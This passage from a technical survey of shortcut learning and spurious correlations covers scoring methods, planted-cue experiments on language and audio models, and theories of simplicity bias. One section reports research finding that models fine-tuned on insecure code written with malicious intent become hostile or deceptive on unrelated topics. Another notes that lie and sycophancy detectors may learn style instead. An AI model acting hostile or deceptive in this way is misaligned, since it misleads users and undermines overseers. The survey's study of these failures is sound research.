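The right condition also depends on how the data arose. When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text influences the label, not the reverse. If a common cause then links the cue to the label, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of the cue across the whole data set, not within each label. Veitch and colleagues deliberately enforced this second condition in a task where it was wrong because the product's category influenced the text. The classifier became more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, which were irrelevant to that task.

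### Necessity and sufficiency

An average effect combines two questions. One is whether the prediction would have been different without the cue, and the other is whether adding the cue would produce the prediction. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) answer them separately:

- PN is the probability that removing the cue would change the prediction, among inputs that have the cue and receive its label.
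- PS is the probability that adding the cue would produce its label, among inputs that lack the cue and receive another label.

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 inputs through a classifier with and without the cue, and the cue never moves a prediction away from its label:

```
predictions of the cue's label without the cue   30
predictions of the cue's label with the cue      90

average effect = (90 − 30) / 100 = 0.60
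PN             = 60 / 90         = 0.67
PS             = 60 / 70         = 0.86
```

The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues is a probability of sufficiency for the classifier's prediction. It measures how often adding the cue changes the prediction to the class paired with the cue, among inputs that lack the cue and that the classifier assigns to another class.

Cheng and colleagues apply PN and PS to words and labels because of a problem with average effects. On Amazon Kindle reviews, they estimated how strongly individual sentiment words affect the label, depending on how many more words of the same sentiment than of the opposite sentiment the rest of the sentence contains. To estimate PN and PS, they must assume that a word never changes the label in opposite directions in different sentences, since they cannot observe a sentence's label both with and without the word.

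| Surplus of words of the same kind | Average effect of a positive word | Average effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

A review that calls a movie both excellent and marvelous is still positive without the word "excellent". The estimated effect of "excellent" is therefore small, and a method that treats words with small effects as spurious may discard it.

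PS is less vulnerable to this than PN. Suppose a word raises the chance of a positive label from 35% to 90% in sentences without other positive words, and from 70% to 94% in sentences with several. The average effect is 0.55 in the first case but 0.24 in the second, and PN falls from 0.61 to 0.26. PS falls only from 0.85 to 0.80, because it is calculated over just the sentences that are not already positive. Cheng and colleagues remove the words with the lowest PN as well as those with the lowest PS, so their method could still discard a genuine sentiment word that often appears alongside others.

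Removing a feature doesn't always reveal its effect on a classifier's prediction. If an X-ray has both a tag and a striped pattern that point to the same class, removing either one may leave the prediction unchanged, even though the classifier relies on both. Adding each cue separately to an X-ray that has neither would reveal both effects.

### Subtracting the effect of the wording

All the scores so far measure how much a cue affects the prediction. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much a language model's answer depends on the meaning of a question, which they call its deep structure. The surface structure is everything else about the text, such as its wording and format.

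Nobody can change the meaning of a text without also changing some of its words. If the answer changes, the new meaning may be responsible, or the model may simply be sensitive to any disturbance. Ideally, the researchers would subtract the effect that the same change in wording would have had with the meaning intact, but no such text exists. They approximate it with a second edit that changes the surface in a similar way and preserves the meaning. This gives the approximated direct causal effect, or ADCE:

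```
ADCE = share of answers that change when meaning and surface change
     − share of answers that change when only the surface changes
```

The calculation has three steps:

1. The model answers all the questions, and the researchers keep those it gets right.
2. They make two edited versions of each of these questions, one with a different meaning and one with the same meaning.
3. The model answers both versions, and the researchers count how many answers differ from the original ones.

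One version of the question "What is 50 times 20?" hides the number 50, and the other hides a neighboring word such as "is". When no single word carries the meaning, a language model rewrites the question.

If 80 of 100 answers change in the first case and 10 of 100 in the second, the ADCE is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The score can range from −1 to 1. The two shares are worth reporting alongside it because a model that changes its answer after every edit and a model that never does both have an ADCE of 0.

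Han and colleagues prove that ADCE is a weighted sum of a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency, provided that every answer that changes with the surface alone also changes with the meaning. In the example, 70 answers then change only when the meaning does. They make up 70 of the 90 answers that stayed the same under the surface edit, so PN is 0.78, and 70 of the 80 that changed under the other edit, so PS is 0.875. The weights are half of 0.90 for PN and half of 0.80 for PS:

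0.45 · 0.78 + 0.40 · 0.875 = 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70

The researchers argue that this makes ADCE a more comprehensive measure than accuracy. But the weights cancel the denominators, so each term is always half of the ADCE. The theorem helps interpret the score but adds no information beyond the two shares. ADCE's advantage over accuracy comes from the edited questions.

### Toxic comments and identity terms

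Han and colleagues then planted a spurious correlation to see whether ADCE would detect it. They used CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity scores between 0 and 1, and linked toxicity to whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a religion. Toxic comments with an identity term and non-toxic comments without one fit the link. The conflict examples were toxic comments without an identity term and non-toxic comments with one.

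They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama-3, a language model from 2024, on 4,526 comments at a time and varied how many of these fit the link:

| Share that fits the link | Comments that fit | Conflict examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,263 | 2,263 |
| 70% | about 3,168 | about 1,358 |
| 90% | about 4,073 | about 453 |
| 100% | 4,526 | 0 |

The test used 200 further comments that fit the link and 200 conflict examples. As the link got stronger, accuracy stayed high on the comments that fit it, while ADCE fell. On the conflict examples, accuracy and ADCE followed similar trends.

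Suppose a model has learned the shortcut of calling a comment toxic because it mentions a religion. The model correctly labels a toxic comment about a religion, but if someone rewrites that comment as a friendly remark about the same religion, the model still calls it toxic. Its answer should have changed, so this error lowers the first share in the formula and therefore the ADCE.

However, strengthening the link also left fewer borderline cases in the training data. Comments that fit the link had toxicity scores above 0.8 or below 0.2, while the conflict examples only had to be above or below 0.5. A model that has learned only from extreme comments may fail to react when a rewrite makes a comment moderately less toxic, whether or not the model uses identity terms. Training another model on equally extreme comments without the link would separate the effect of the link from the effect of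 having fewer borderline cases. Accuracy on the fitting comments may also have stayed high partly because clear cases are easier to classify.

ADCE also does not show which surface feature a model relies on. The rewriting procedure checks whether the correct answer has changed, but not whether the identity term is still there. If a rewrite removes both the insult and the mention of a religion, a model that relies only on that mention changes its answer and appears to have understood the comment. A test for the planted cue would hold the identity term fixed in one set of rewrites and change only that term in another.

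### What the ADCE score leaves out

ADCE ignores every question the model gets wrong, because the calculation starts from correct answers. Suppose a model follows the cue on 160 of 200 conflict examples and gets them wrong. ADCE uses only the other 40, on which the model probably relied on the meaning, so the score may be high. The smaller sample also makes the score less precise. An ADCE of 0.70 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 40 questions, compared with 3 points with 200. Two models with different accuracy are also scored on different questions, which makes their ADCEs hard to compare.

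The ADCE score can differ widely from accuracy. In an experiment with multiplication questions, the researchers added noise to the data, and Llama-3's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 3.1% while its ADCE fell only from 0.733 to 0.444. The 0.444 describes the 3% of questions that the model still got right. The paper prints identical results for noisy text and for wrong labels, so at least one of its two tables must be wrong, but the problem with the score is the same for both kinds of noise.

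The result without noise has a different weakness. The share of answers that changed with the surface alone was 0.264, and adding the ADCE of 0.733 gives 0.997 for the share that changed with the meaning. Almost every answer changed when the researchers hid a number or the word "times", which is unsurprising because the question then has no definite answer. Since the share that changed with the meaning was almost at its maximum, the ADCE mainly reflected how well the model coped with a missing word that did not matter.

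For questions without such key words, the score depends on the language model that rewrites them. Han and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite each question and then answer the new version. They kept a rewrite if it had the intended effect on Claude's answer, which was either to change it or to leave it the same, and otherwise asked Claude to try again. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the 12 models they evaluated. This favors it over the other models on the two tasks with rewritten questions, because most of the selected versions were ones to which it had responded as a model with a high ADCE would. The CivilComments experiment avoids this problem because the model evaluated was Llama-3, but Claude still judged which rewrites counted as toxic.

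The subtraction also assumes that both edits change the surface equally, and some of the published examples make this doubtful. One original question is about what people aim to do at work. The version with a new meaning is about work breaks, and the "surface" version is about overtime. Changing "work" to "overtime" also changes the meaning, even if the answer stays the same. In another example, the model has to decide whether Sarah's having a pet implies that she has a dog. In the surface version, it has to decide whether her having a dog implies that she has a car. The answer is "no" both times, but for different reasons. A model that fails on the second version may have trouble with the new problem rather than the wording.

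Han and colleagues checked the method on simulated data in which they could calculate the true effects. ADCE rose and fell with the true effect of the deep feature. The simulation represented the deep and surface features as two separate numbers, so it could not test whether a language model can separate them in text.

### Finding candidate cues automatically

Most of these scores require the experimenter to know the cue already. UNMASK, the search method that Ravuru and Srivastava presented in August 2026, generates candidate cues and then tests whether a classifier uses them. GPT-4o, a language model, is given training examples without their labels and generates superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, it produced 625 patterns. The researchers merged duplicates, kept patterns whose association with a label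 appeared in two separate parts of the data, and selected the top ten.

For each pattern, GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. A person reviewed 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

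Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, and confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. The drops appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
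| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

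RoBERTa's results show that two models trained on the same data can use different associations. Ravuru and Srivastava draw a similar conclusion from the last row, where neither model seems to use the pattern with the strongest association. That conclusion is less secure because they had only 27 edited examples. The average drop was 7.4 points, larger than for one of the patterns they confirmed, and they calculated that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect.

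They also tried the method on movie reviews, where it selected patterns such as containing "excellent" or "terrible". It confirmed none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples, with average drops below one point. The researchers had expected this because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. But the result doesn't show that the classifier ignores these words. An edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to leave or add other negative wording, which can support the same prediction because of the redundancy that Cheng and colleagues describe.

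On CivilComments, an effect can look too large when a comment contains several patterns, because the edit removes them together. Removing interjections this way lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24.3 points, but the effect was no longer significant when the edit left the other patterns in place. Removing frequent use of "you" lowered the probability by 39.7 points, though some of that drop may be due to insults removed in the same edit. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each drop as an upper limit on what the individual pattern contributes.

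Retraining is another way to check whether the patterns matter. The researchers retrained BERT to rely less on the patterns they had confirmed on MNLI, then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on word overlap. The best method raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. When they applied the same kind of retraining to the unconfirmed patterns in IMDB reviews, most methods left accuracy on ordinary reviews within half a percentage point of the original 92.1%, and accuracy on reviews from other sources mostly stayed the same or fell.

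## Which feature models follow when two predict the label

BERT and RoBERTa relied on partly different cues, but models follow some features over almost any other. The most detailed evidence comes from the 2026 experiment with Spanish code and English prose, in which researchers tested 663 pairs of features, one of which was language and code.

### Pairing 37 text features

Each of the 37 features has two values, such as formal or casual. Some features are mechanical, such as all capitals or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits ("4" for "a"). Others concern style, structure or content, such as hedging, telling a story or making false claims. For each pair of features, the researchers trained a classifier on two opposite cells of the 2 × 2 grid, such as English prose and Spanish code, and tested it on the other two. They then reversed the correlation, training on English code and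 Spanish prose. This made 1,326 contests in total.

The planting is perfect and neither feature is the intended one, so the experiment only measures which of the two a classifier prefers.

The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right two feature values. Short programs added the mechanical features. Both classes covered the same topics, so the topic could not reveal the label. Differences in length predicted which feature a model followed only 53% of the time, and differences in topic or paragraph layout did no better than chance, at 50%.

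The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The researchers made classifiers from it in two ways. They fine-tuned it, adjusting all its weights until it answered "X" or "Y" correctly after each training passage. They also left the model unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The main probe used the average activation over the passage.

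### From log-odds to feature strength

For each conflict passage, the researchers recorded how strongly the classifier favored feature A's label over feature B's:

log-odds = ln [P(A's label) / P(B's label)]

Log-odds are measured in nats. Zero means even odds, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by 2.7. The "feature difference" between A and B is the average log-odds over the two test cells, so it is positive if the classifier follows A.

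One test compared emotional tone with false claims as predictors of the label. The classifier labeled an emotional but accurate passage about bones "emotional" with log-odds of 10.4 nats, or about 33,000 to 1. It labeled a neutral passage about ocean tides "not emotional" with log-odds of 5.6 nats, or 270 to 1, although every sentence in it was false. If these passages were typical of their cells, the feature difference would be 8.0 nats in favor of emotional tone. Both answers have probabilities above 99.6%, so reporting them as probabilities would hide how much they differ.

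The researchers then gave every feature a single number, its strength, so that

feature difference between A and B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting the result of their game. The researchers chose the strengths that best fit all the measured differences. Only gaps between strengths matter, so the strength of false claims can be set to zero for a worked prediction. In a contest between first-person voice and false claims, two sample passages had log-odds of 8.8 and 8.0 nats in favor of first-person voice:

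```
emotional tone − false claims  = (10.4 + 5.6) / 2 = 8.0
first person   − false claims  = (8.8 + 8.0) / 2  = 8.4
first person   − emotional tone = 8.4 − 8.0       = 0.4
```

The predicted odds between first-person voice and emotional tone are therefore only 1.5 to 1, which is nearly a tie. The real strengths are more reliable because they are based on hundreds of contests instead of four passages.

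To test the idea, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths and predicted the missing result. They predicted the right winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The predicted sizes of the differences fit less closely, scoring 0.74 with fine-tuning and 0.85 with probes on a scale where 1 is perfect. The results also almost always fit a ranking. If A beat B and B beat C, then A beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. If winners were random, a quarter of all triplets would be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

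### Why probes and fine-tuned classifiers disagree

For probes, a short calculation explains why a single number works. Suppose a passage's average activation is a baseline plus or minus a vector **a** for feature A, and plus or minus a vector **b** for feature B. The two training classes then lie at **a** + **b** and −(**a** + **b**) from the baseline, and the probe points along the line between them. For a conflict passage at **a** − **b**, the probe's score is proportional to

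(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

The probe follows whichever feature moves the average activation further. Each feature has its own strength, and the margin is the difference between the two strengths. The measured strengths fit this well, even for unusual features like leetspeak.

Fine-tuned classifiers ranked the features differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.63 between the two sets of strengths (1 would mean the same order). Inserted marks, such as a single planted word, were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average activation would suggest. This is probably because averaging over a whole passage dilutes the effect of one word, while a fine-tuned model can learn to pick it out. Activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer, tracked the fine-tuning strengths better (0.85), which is consistent with this explanation.

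The rankings were similar in four other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their probe rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 to 0.99, and their fine-tuning rankings at 0.82 to 0.92.

### Lying and sycophancy lose to style

The weakest features included ones that matter for AI safety: false claims, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) and a writer's references to being an AI. Leetspeak and the language a text is written in, which affect almost every word, were among the strongest. Someone who trains a lie detector on data in which the lies are more formal may therefore get one that detects formality instead.

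Exaggerating the weaker feature, for instance by making every sentence a blatant lie, moved fine-tuned classifiers toward it by an average of 3.7 nats. This reversed 58% of near-ties, but the average shift was too small to reverse clear wins, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats. Probes moved by 0.22 nats, and only one of the 663 contests changed its winner. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, especially harmful advice.

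Conflict examples in the training data helped more. The researchers added a whole third cell labeled by the weaker feature, which moved almost every pair toward that feature by 10 to 20 nats. In 69% of cases, the classifier also followed the weaker feature in the fourth cell, which was still absent from training. It consistently failed to do so when the features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7 nats, mostly for lying and similar behaviors. When the researchers instead scattered conflict examples through the data, the effect depended on the number of examples, not their share of the training set.

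When the two features were evenly matched, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label and used neither feature. Repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier followed.

### Naming the intended feature

The researchers also tried telling the model what to look for. In one prompt, they asked it to classify passages by the number of specific figures and ignore everything else. They compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form.

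With fine-tuning, naming a feature made the classifier follow it more in the large majority of cases, and usually also when the classifier had been favoring the other feature. The classifier followed some of the strongest features less when they were named, perhaps because it already followed them so closely that there was little room for an increase. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming a feature made the classifier follow it more even when the feature was lying.

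The main probe's results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instruction seems to change which information the model uses to answer, while the model's representation of the passage stays much the same.

### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

The model usually learned the same feature whichever way the researchers planted the correlation, as it always would if only strength mattered. But it learned mood when they fine-tuned it to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, and confidence when they fine-tuned it to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature it learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with the use of parentheses.

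This happened almost exclusively with fine-tuning. That is consistent with the calculation for probes, in which reversing the correlation only swaps the factors (**a** + **b**) and (**a** − **b**) and leaves their product unchanged. Most of the affected pairs had correlated activations, but other correlated pairs showed no large difference. The researchers found no rule that predicts which pairs are affected, so an experimenter who plants a correlation in only one direction could draw the wrong conclusion about an affected pair.

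### The researchers' own doubts

A person designed the experiments, but AI agents carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up says it is more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions is wrong, and gives the overall story around an 80% chance of being right. Its main concern is the generated passages, which the researchers only spot-checked. The writer and the checker were also both Claude models, so a shared misunderstanding could have gone unnoticed.

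The ranking may not hold for more complicated data either. When the researchers made six features predict the label together, probes and fine-tuned classifiers agreed less than they had on pairs of features. How much less depended on which layer of the model the probe used.

### Copies of a cause in the Spurious Tokens Game

The passages in that experiment had no correct answer on conflict examples. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, used a task with a known rule, which they call the Spurious Tokens Game. (They are a different group from the one that proposed ADCE.) A language model receives eight numbers about a person and has to predict whether the person's cancer risk is high or low. Only three of the numbers matter:

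```
score = 1.2 · smoking + 0.7 · weight − exercise
risk  = high if the score is at least 7.2, otherwise low
```

In training, yellow fingers is 1.5 times smoking, clothing size equals weight, and hormones is half of exercise, apart from rounding. The last two numbers, room size and a gene, are irrelevant. In the shifted test, all the numbers are independent, so the split is balanced rather than reversed.

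Random guessing scores 50% on this easy version. But if the inputs were uniform whole numbers from 1 to 10, only about a third of people would be high-risk, and always answering "low" would score about 66%. Several models scored below 56%, which suggests that the researchers balanced the classes. The paper gives no chance level for the hard version, which has 14 variables and asks for a value from 0 to 100. If answers are whole numbers that must match exactly, random guessing would score about 1%, but always giving a common answer could score more.

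The table shows accuracy in percent on the aligned test and then on the shifted test. The three open models are from 2024.

| Model | Easy, 400 training examples | Easy, 800 | Easy, 1,600 | Hard, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 62.3 → 53.5 | 89.5 → 60.8 | 95.5 → 65.3 | 32.2 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0 → 53.5 | 94.5 → 79.0 | 95.5 → 79.8 | 56.6 → 25.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 → 86.3 | 93.3 → 64.5 | 96.0 → 88.3 | 57.8 → 49.6 |

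With 400 examples, the two small models had hardly learned the task, so their small drops don't show robustness. With 1,600, all three models scored about 96% on the aligned test but differed by up to 23 points on the shifted one. Nothing in the training data favors weight over clothing size, and a model that uses the average of the two fits equally well. The drops therefore show how much each model happened to rely on each feature. Some of the drop may also come from unfamiliar values, since hormone values never exceeded 5 in training but can reach 10 in the shifted test.

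The amount of data doesn't easily explain Llama's fall to 64.5% with 800 examples, because it did well both with fewer examples and with more. The researchers used one random seed throughout. A different seed might have given another result, as it did for closely matched features in the pairing experiment.

Han and colleagues then added information about the intended features. In their method, causal attention tuning, an assistant language model marks which words matter for each answer. For each answer, the method compares the average attention C on the marked words (how much the model draws on them) with the average attention N on the others, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

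penalty = max(0, α − C/N)

The penalty disappears once the ratio reaches the chosen threshold α. Across all models and task versions, the method raised accuracy on the shifted test by an average of 7.6 points. Llama's score with 800 examples rose from 64.5% to 90.5%. The training examples were the same, so the marked words caused the improvement, much as naming a feature did in the prompt. However, the researchers tried several values of α on the easy version, which gave their method more chances to do well than ordinary training had.

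### Spurious patterns in post-training

The label in these tests is a class or a number, but *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* planted patterns in the longer answers that developers use to train chatbots, and compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor a good answer over a bad one to the same prompt, and KTO trains it on answers marked individually as good or bad. The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine data sets, in which 10% or 90% of the examples had the pattern.

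The table shows the three models' mean accuracy, in percent, first with 10% and then with 90% spurious data. It leaves out two instruction-following tasks on which most models scored close to zero.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: good answers contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Math: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
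| Questions on a document: good answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a document: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document: answers come from late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a document: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
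| Instructions: answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

More spurious data often made no difference, and SFT's accuracy on math with a restricted range rose by 10.5 points. The large drops occurred where following the pattern forces a wrong answer, as the "no answer" pattern does. Accuracy can't show whether a model has learned to put dates in its answers, because the model can still answer correctly, but counting the unnecessary dates would.

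The paper concludes that DPO and KTO can be relatively robust in math and that SFT does better on questions about documents. Those differences in accuracy were already present with 10% spurious data, and the experiment included no models trained on clean data. SFT also went through the data three times, while DPO went through it once with a learning rate about a seventh as large, so DPO may have kept its accuracy by staying closer to the original model. In the pairing experiment, models trained with DPO and SFT followed the same feature in every clearly separated pair tested with both methods.

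### Background sounds

In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed sounds such as coughing or a chainsaw with unrelated backgrounds such as rain or a siren. The classifier gets one or five labeled clips for each of five classes and then classifies new clips, so chance accuracy is 20%. In the matched test, the new clips have the same backgrounds as the labeled clips of their class. In the mismatched test, they have backgrounds that may also occur with other classes.

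The table shows percent accuracy on the matched test, then the mismatched test, with five labeled clips per class. The first method assigns each clip to the class with the nearest average. The second, Proto-LP, also uses similarities among all the unlabeled test clips.

| Audio model | Nearest class average | Proto-LP |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with four layers | 71.9 → 61.2 | 56.6 → 54.6 |
| CLAP | 95.3 → 87.0 | 97.4 → 95.7 |
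| AudioMAE | 93.1 → 80.0 | 97.5 → 95.1 |
| AST | 95.9 → 87.4 | 97.6 → 95.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7 → 85.0 | 98.2 → 96.7 |

Large pretrained models were far more accurate than the small network, but the simple method still lost 8 to 13 points when it used them. The researchers kept these models frozen, so the reliance on backgrounds arose when the classifier compared new clips with the labeled ones. More labeled clips could widen the gap, which for the small network grew from 2.3 points with one clip per class to 10.8 with five, perhaps because five clips show a class's usual backgrounds better than one.

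The gap also grew with the volume of the background, which the paper calls the strength of the spurious correlation. A louder background is easier to detect but doesn't predict the class any better. In a separate test, the researchers rearranged the pairings so that the test classes shared their backgrounds much more, and accuracy fell further.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that a background mostly changes the length of a clip's activation vector rather than its direction, so methods that compare only directions should be more robust. Their results for the large models don't support this. A classifier that compares directions had a slightly larger gap than its ordinary counterpart on all four models, for example 10.4 points against 9.4 on Qwen2-Audio. Proto-LP's advantage may instead come from information in the unlabeled test clips.

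The September 2026 study *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* found that a model doesn't learn every correlation in its training data. The researchers planted five correlations by choosing real recordings in which a target sound and a second sound occur together. The table shows recall in percent, first without and then with the second sound, for these models and for control models trained without it. Recall here averages the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the model classified correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

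| Target and second sound | Control model | Model trained with the correlation | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 89.9 → 80.1 | 86.8 → 94.3 | 17.3 |
| Bird, wind | 76.2 → 84.5 | 71.3 → 88.9 | 9.3 |
| Car, male speech | 80.7 → 81.3 | 76.7 → 89.7 | 12.4 |
| Liquid, female speech | 82.9 → 82.9 | 57.9 → 84.7 | 26.8 |
| Dog, clock | 85.6 → 82.1 | 79.7 → 79.1 | 2.9 |

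Four of the models did significantly better with the second sound, but the dog model did not (p = 0.433). The last column corrects for differences between the two sets of recordings. For birds, the control model also did better on the clips with wind, so about half of the apparent benefit did not come from the planted correlation. Each test had only about 50 target clips, so the corrected figures are rough. The paper doesn't explain why the clock made no significant difference for dogs, but barking may be easier to recognize than a clock.

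The study's main purpose was to find such shortcuts without knowing the cue. Its method silences short stretches of a recording to find which ones affect the prediction, uses six audio-language models to describe those stretches, and identifies recurring descriptions. It reported "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquids. For birds it reported only "continuous sound", and for dogs it correctly reported no clock.

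### Predictive strength and ease of learning

One explanation for these preferences is that models follow the better predictor. This explains the results on Colored MNIST, where models trained the ordinary way rely on color or shape, depending on which matches more labels. It can't explain the pairing experiment, where both features predicted the training labels perfectly and models still clearly preferred one in most pairings.

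Models may also prefer the feature that is easier to learn. The effect of volume in SpurAudio and the strength of leetspeak both support this. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) makes ease of learning measurable by estimating how fast a network would fit labels based on a given feature. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) offers a proof that training favors shortcuts, but the proof assumes what it needs to show, that shortcuts require much less optimization effort than the causal feature.

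How a feature's predictiveness and difficulty combine to influence a network depends partly on the type of network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained networks on strings of bits, where each feature was whether a certain group of bits contained an odd number of ones. Larger groups make a feature harder to learn, and noise makes it less predictive. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, were less sensitive to noise than simpler networks but more sensitive to group size.

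Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put both influences on one scale. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data, which has two parts:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N · extra bits per example that the rule predicts imperfectly

Suppose a rule based on shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one based on color but saves 0.1 bits per training example. Color then gives the shorter total description up to 20,000 examples, and shape beyond that. More data does not always help, because with enough examples a complicated but unreliable cue can also save more bits than it adds. The researchers tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with added watermarks, which were highly predictive but required a network to memorize many patterns. The networks moved from one feature to another in the order the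 theory predicted.

The theory also fits two results from the pairing experiment. If both features predict the label perfectly, the more complicated rule never shortens the description, however much data there is, so the model always follows the simpler one. The theory also suggests why the number of conflict examples mattered more than their share. Describing which 50 of 1,000 labels break the cue's rule takes about 286 bits, and describing 50 of 10,000 takes about 454. Describing 500 of 10,000, the same share as in the first case, takes about 2,864.

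### What the model already represents

Neither explanation accounts for what makes a feature simple for a particular model. The pairing experiment suggests that this depends on pretraining, since a probe leaves the model unchanged and can use only what the model already represents. The near-identical probe rankings in models from different developers suggest that pretraining on different text leads to similar preferences. Naming a feature in an instruction can also change which feature a fine-tuned model follows, even though it changes neither the passages nor how well each feature predicts the label.

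Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that it also matters how probable a correlation is under the pretrained model. An improbable one causes larger errors at first and therefore larger updates to the weights. Their main example is a model that becomes hostile or deceptive on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on insecure code. The code came from a prompt that asked for hidden vulnerabilities, so every example also contained signs of malicious intent. Earlier work found that the same kind of code did not have this effect when the data presented it as educational.

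The researchers fine-tuned a model once, identified the main direction of change in its weights, then trained it again while blocking changes in that direction. This removed all the measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model and kept 98% of its improvement on the coding task. In a model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. These results show that the unwanted behavior depended largely on one direction of change. They are weaker evidence about the role of surprise, because the experiments did not vary how surprising a correlation was while holding its other properties fixed.

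## Why a pass or a failure can be misread

When researchers named a feature in the prompt, a fine-tuned model's answers changed while its representation of the passage stayed much the same. A model can therefore represent a feature without using it. A test with a planted cue records only answers, so finding out what the model has learned takes further evidence.

### A failure does not show that the intended feature was not learned

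A network that misclassifies most waterbirds on land as landbirds may not have learned the features of waterbirds, or it may have learned them but still give more weight to the background. To investigate which, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained them on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. They trained one more network on birds against plain gray. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

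| Training pictures | Test: birds on scenery | Test: birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94 |
| Birds on gray | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network that saw no exceptions in training scored only 38.4% on scenery. But it scored 94% on gray, about as well as the network trained without a correlation, so it could recognize the birds.

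A network's score for a picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background. If a duck adds 2 points for "waterbird" and a forest adds 3 for "landbird", the network classifies the picture as "landbird". On a gray background, the duck's 2 points are enough for the right classification.

This suggests a simple repair, which is to retrain only the last layer. In such a network, that layer multiplies each feature computed by the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small set of examples in which all groups were equally large, a method they call deep feature reweighting. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after retraining.

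| Data set | Cue | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
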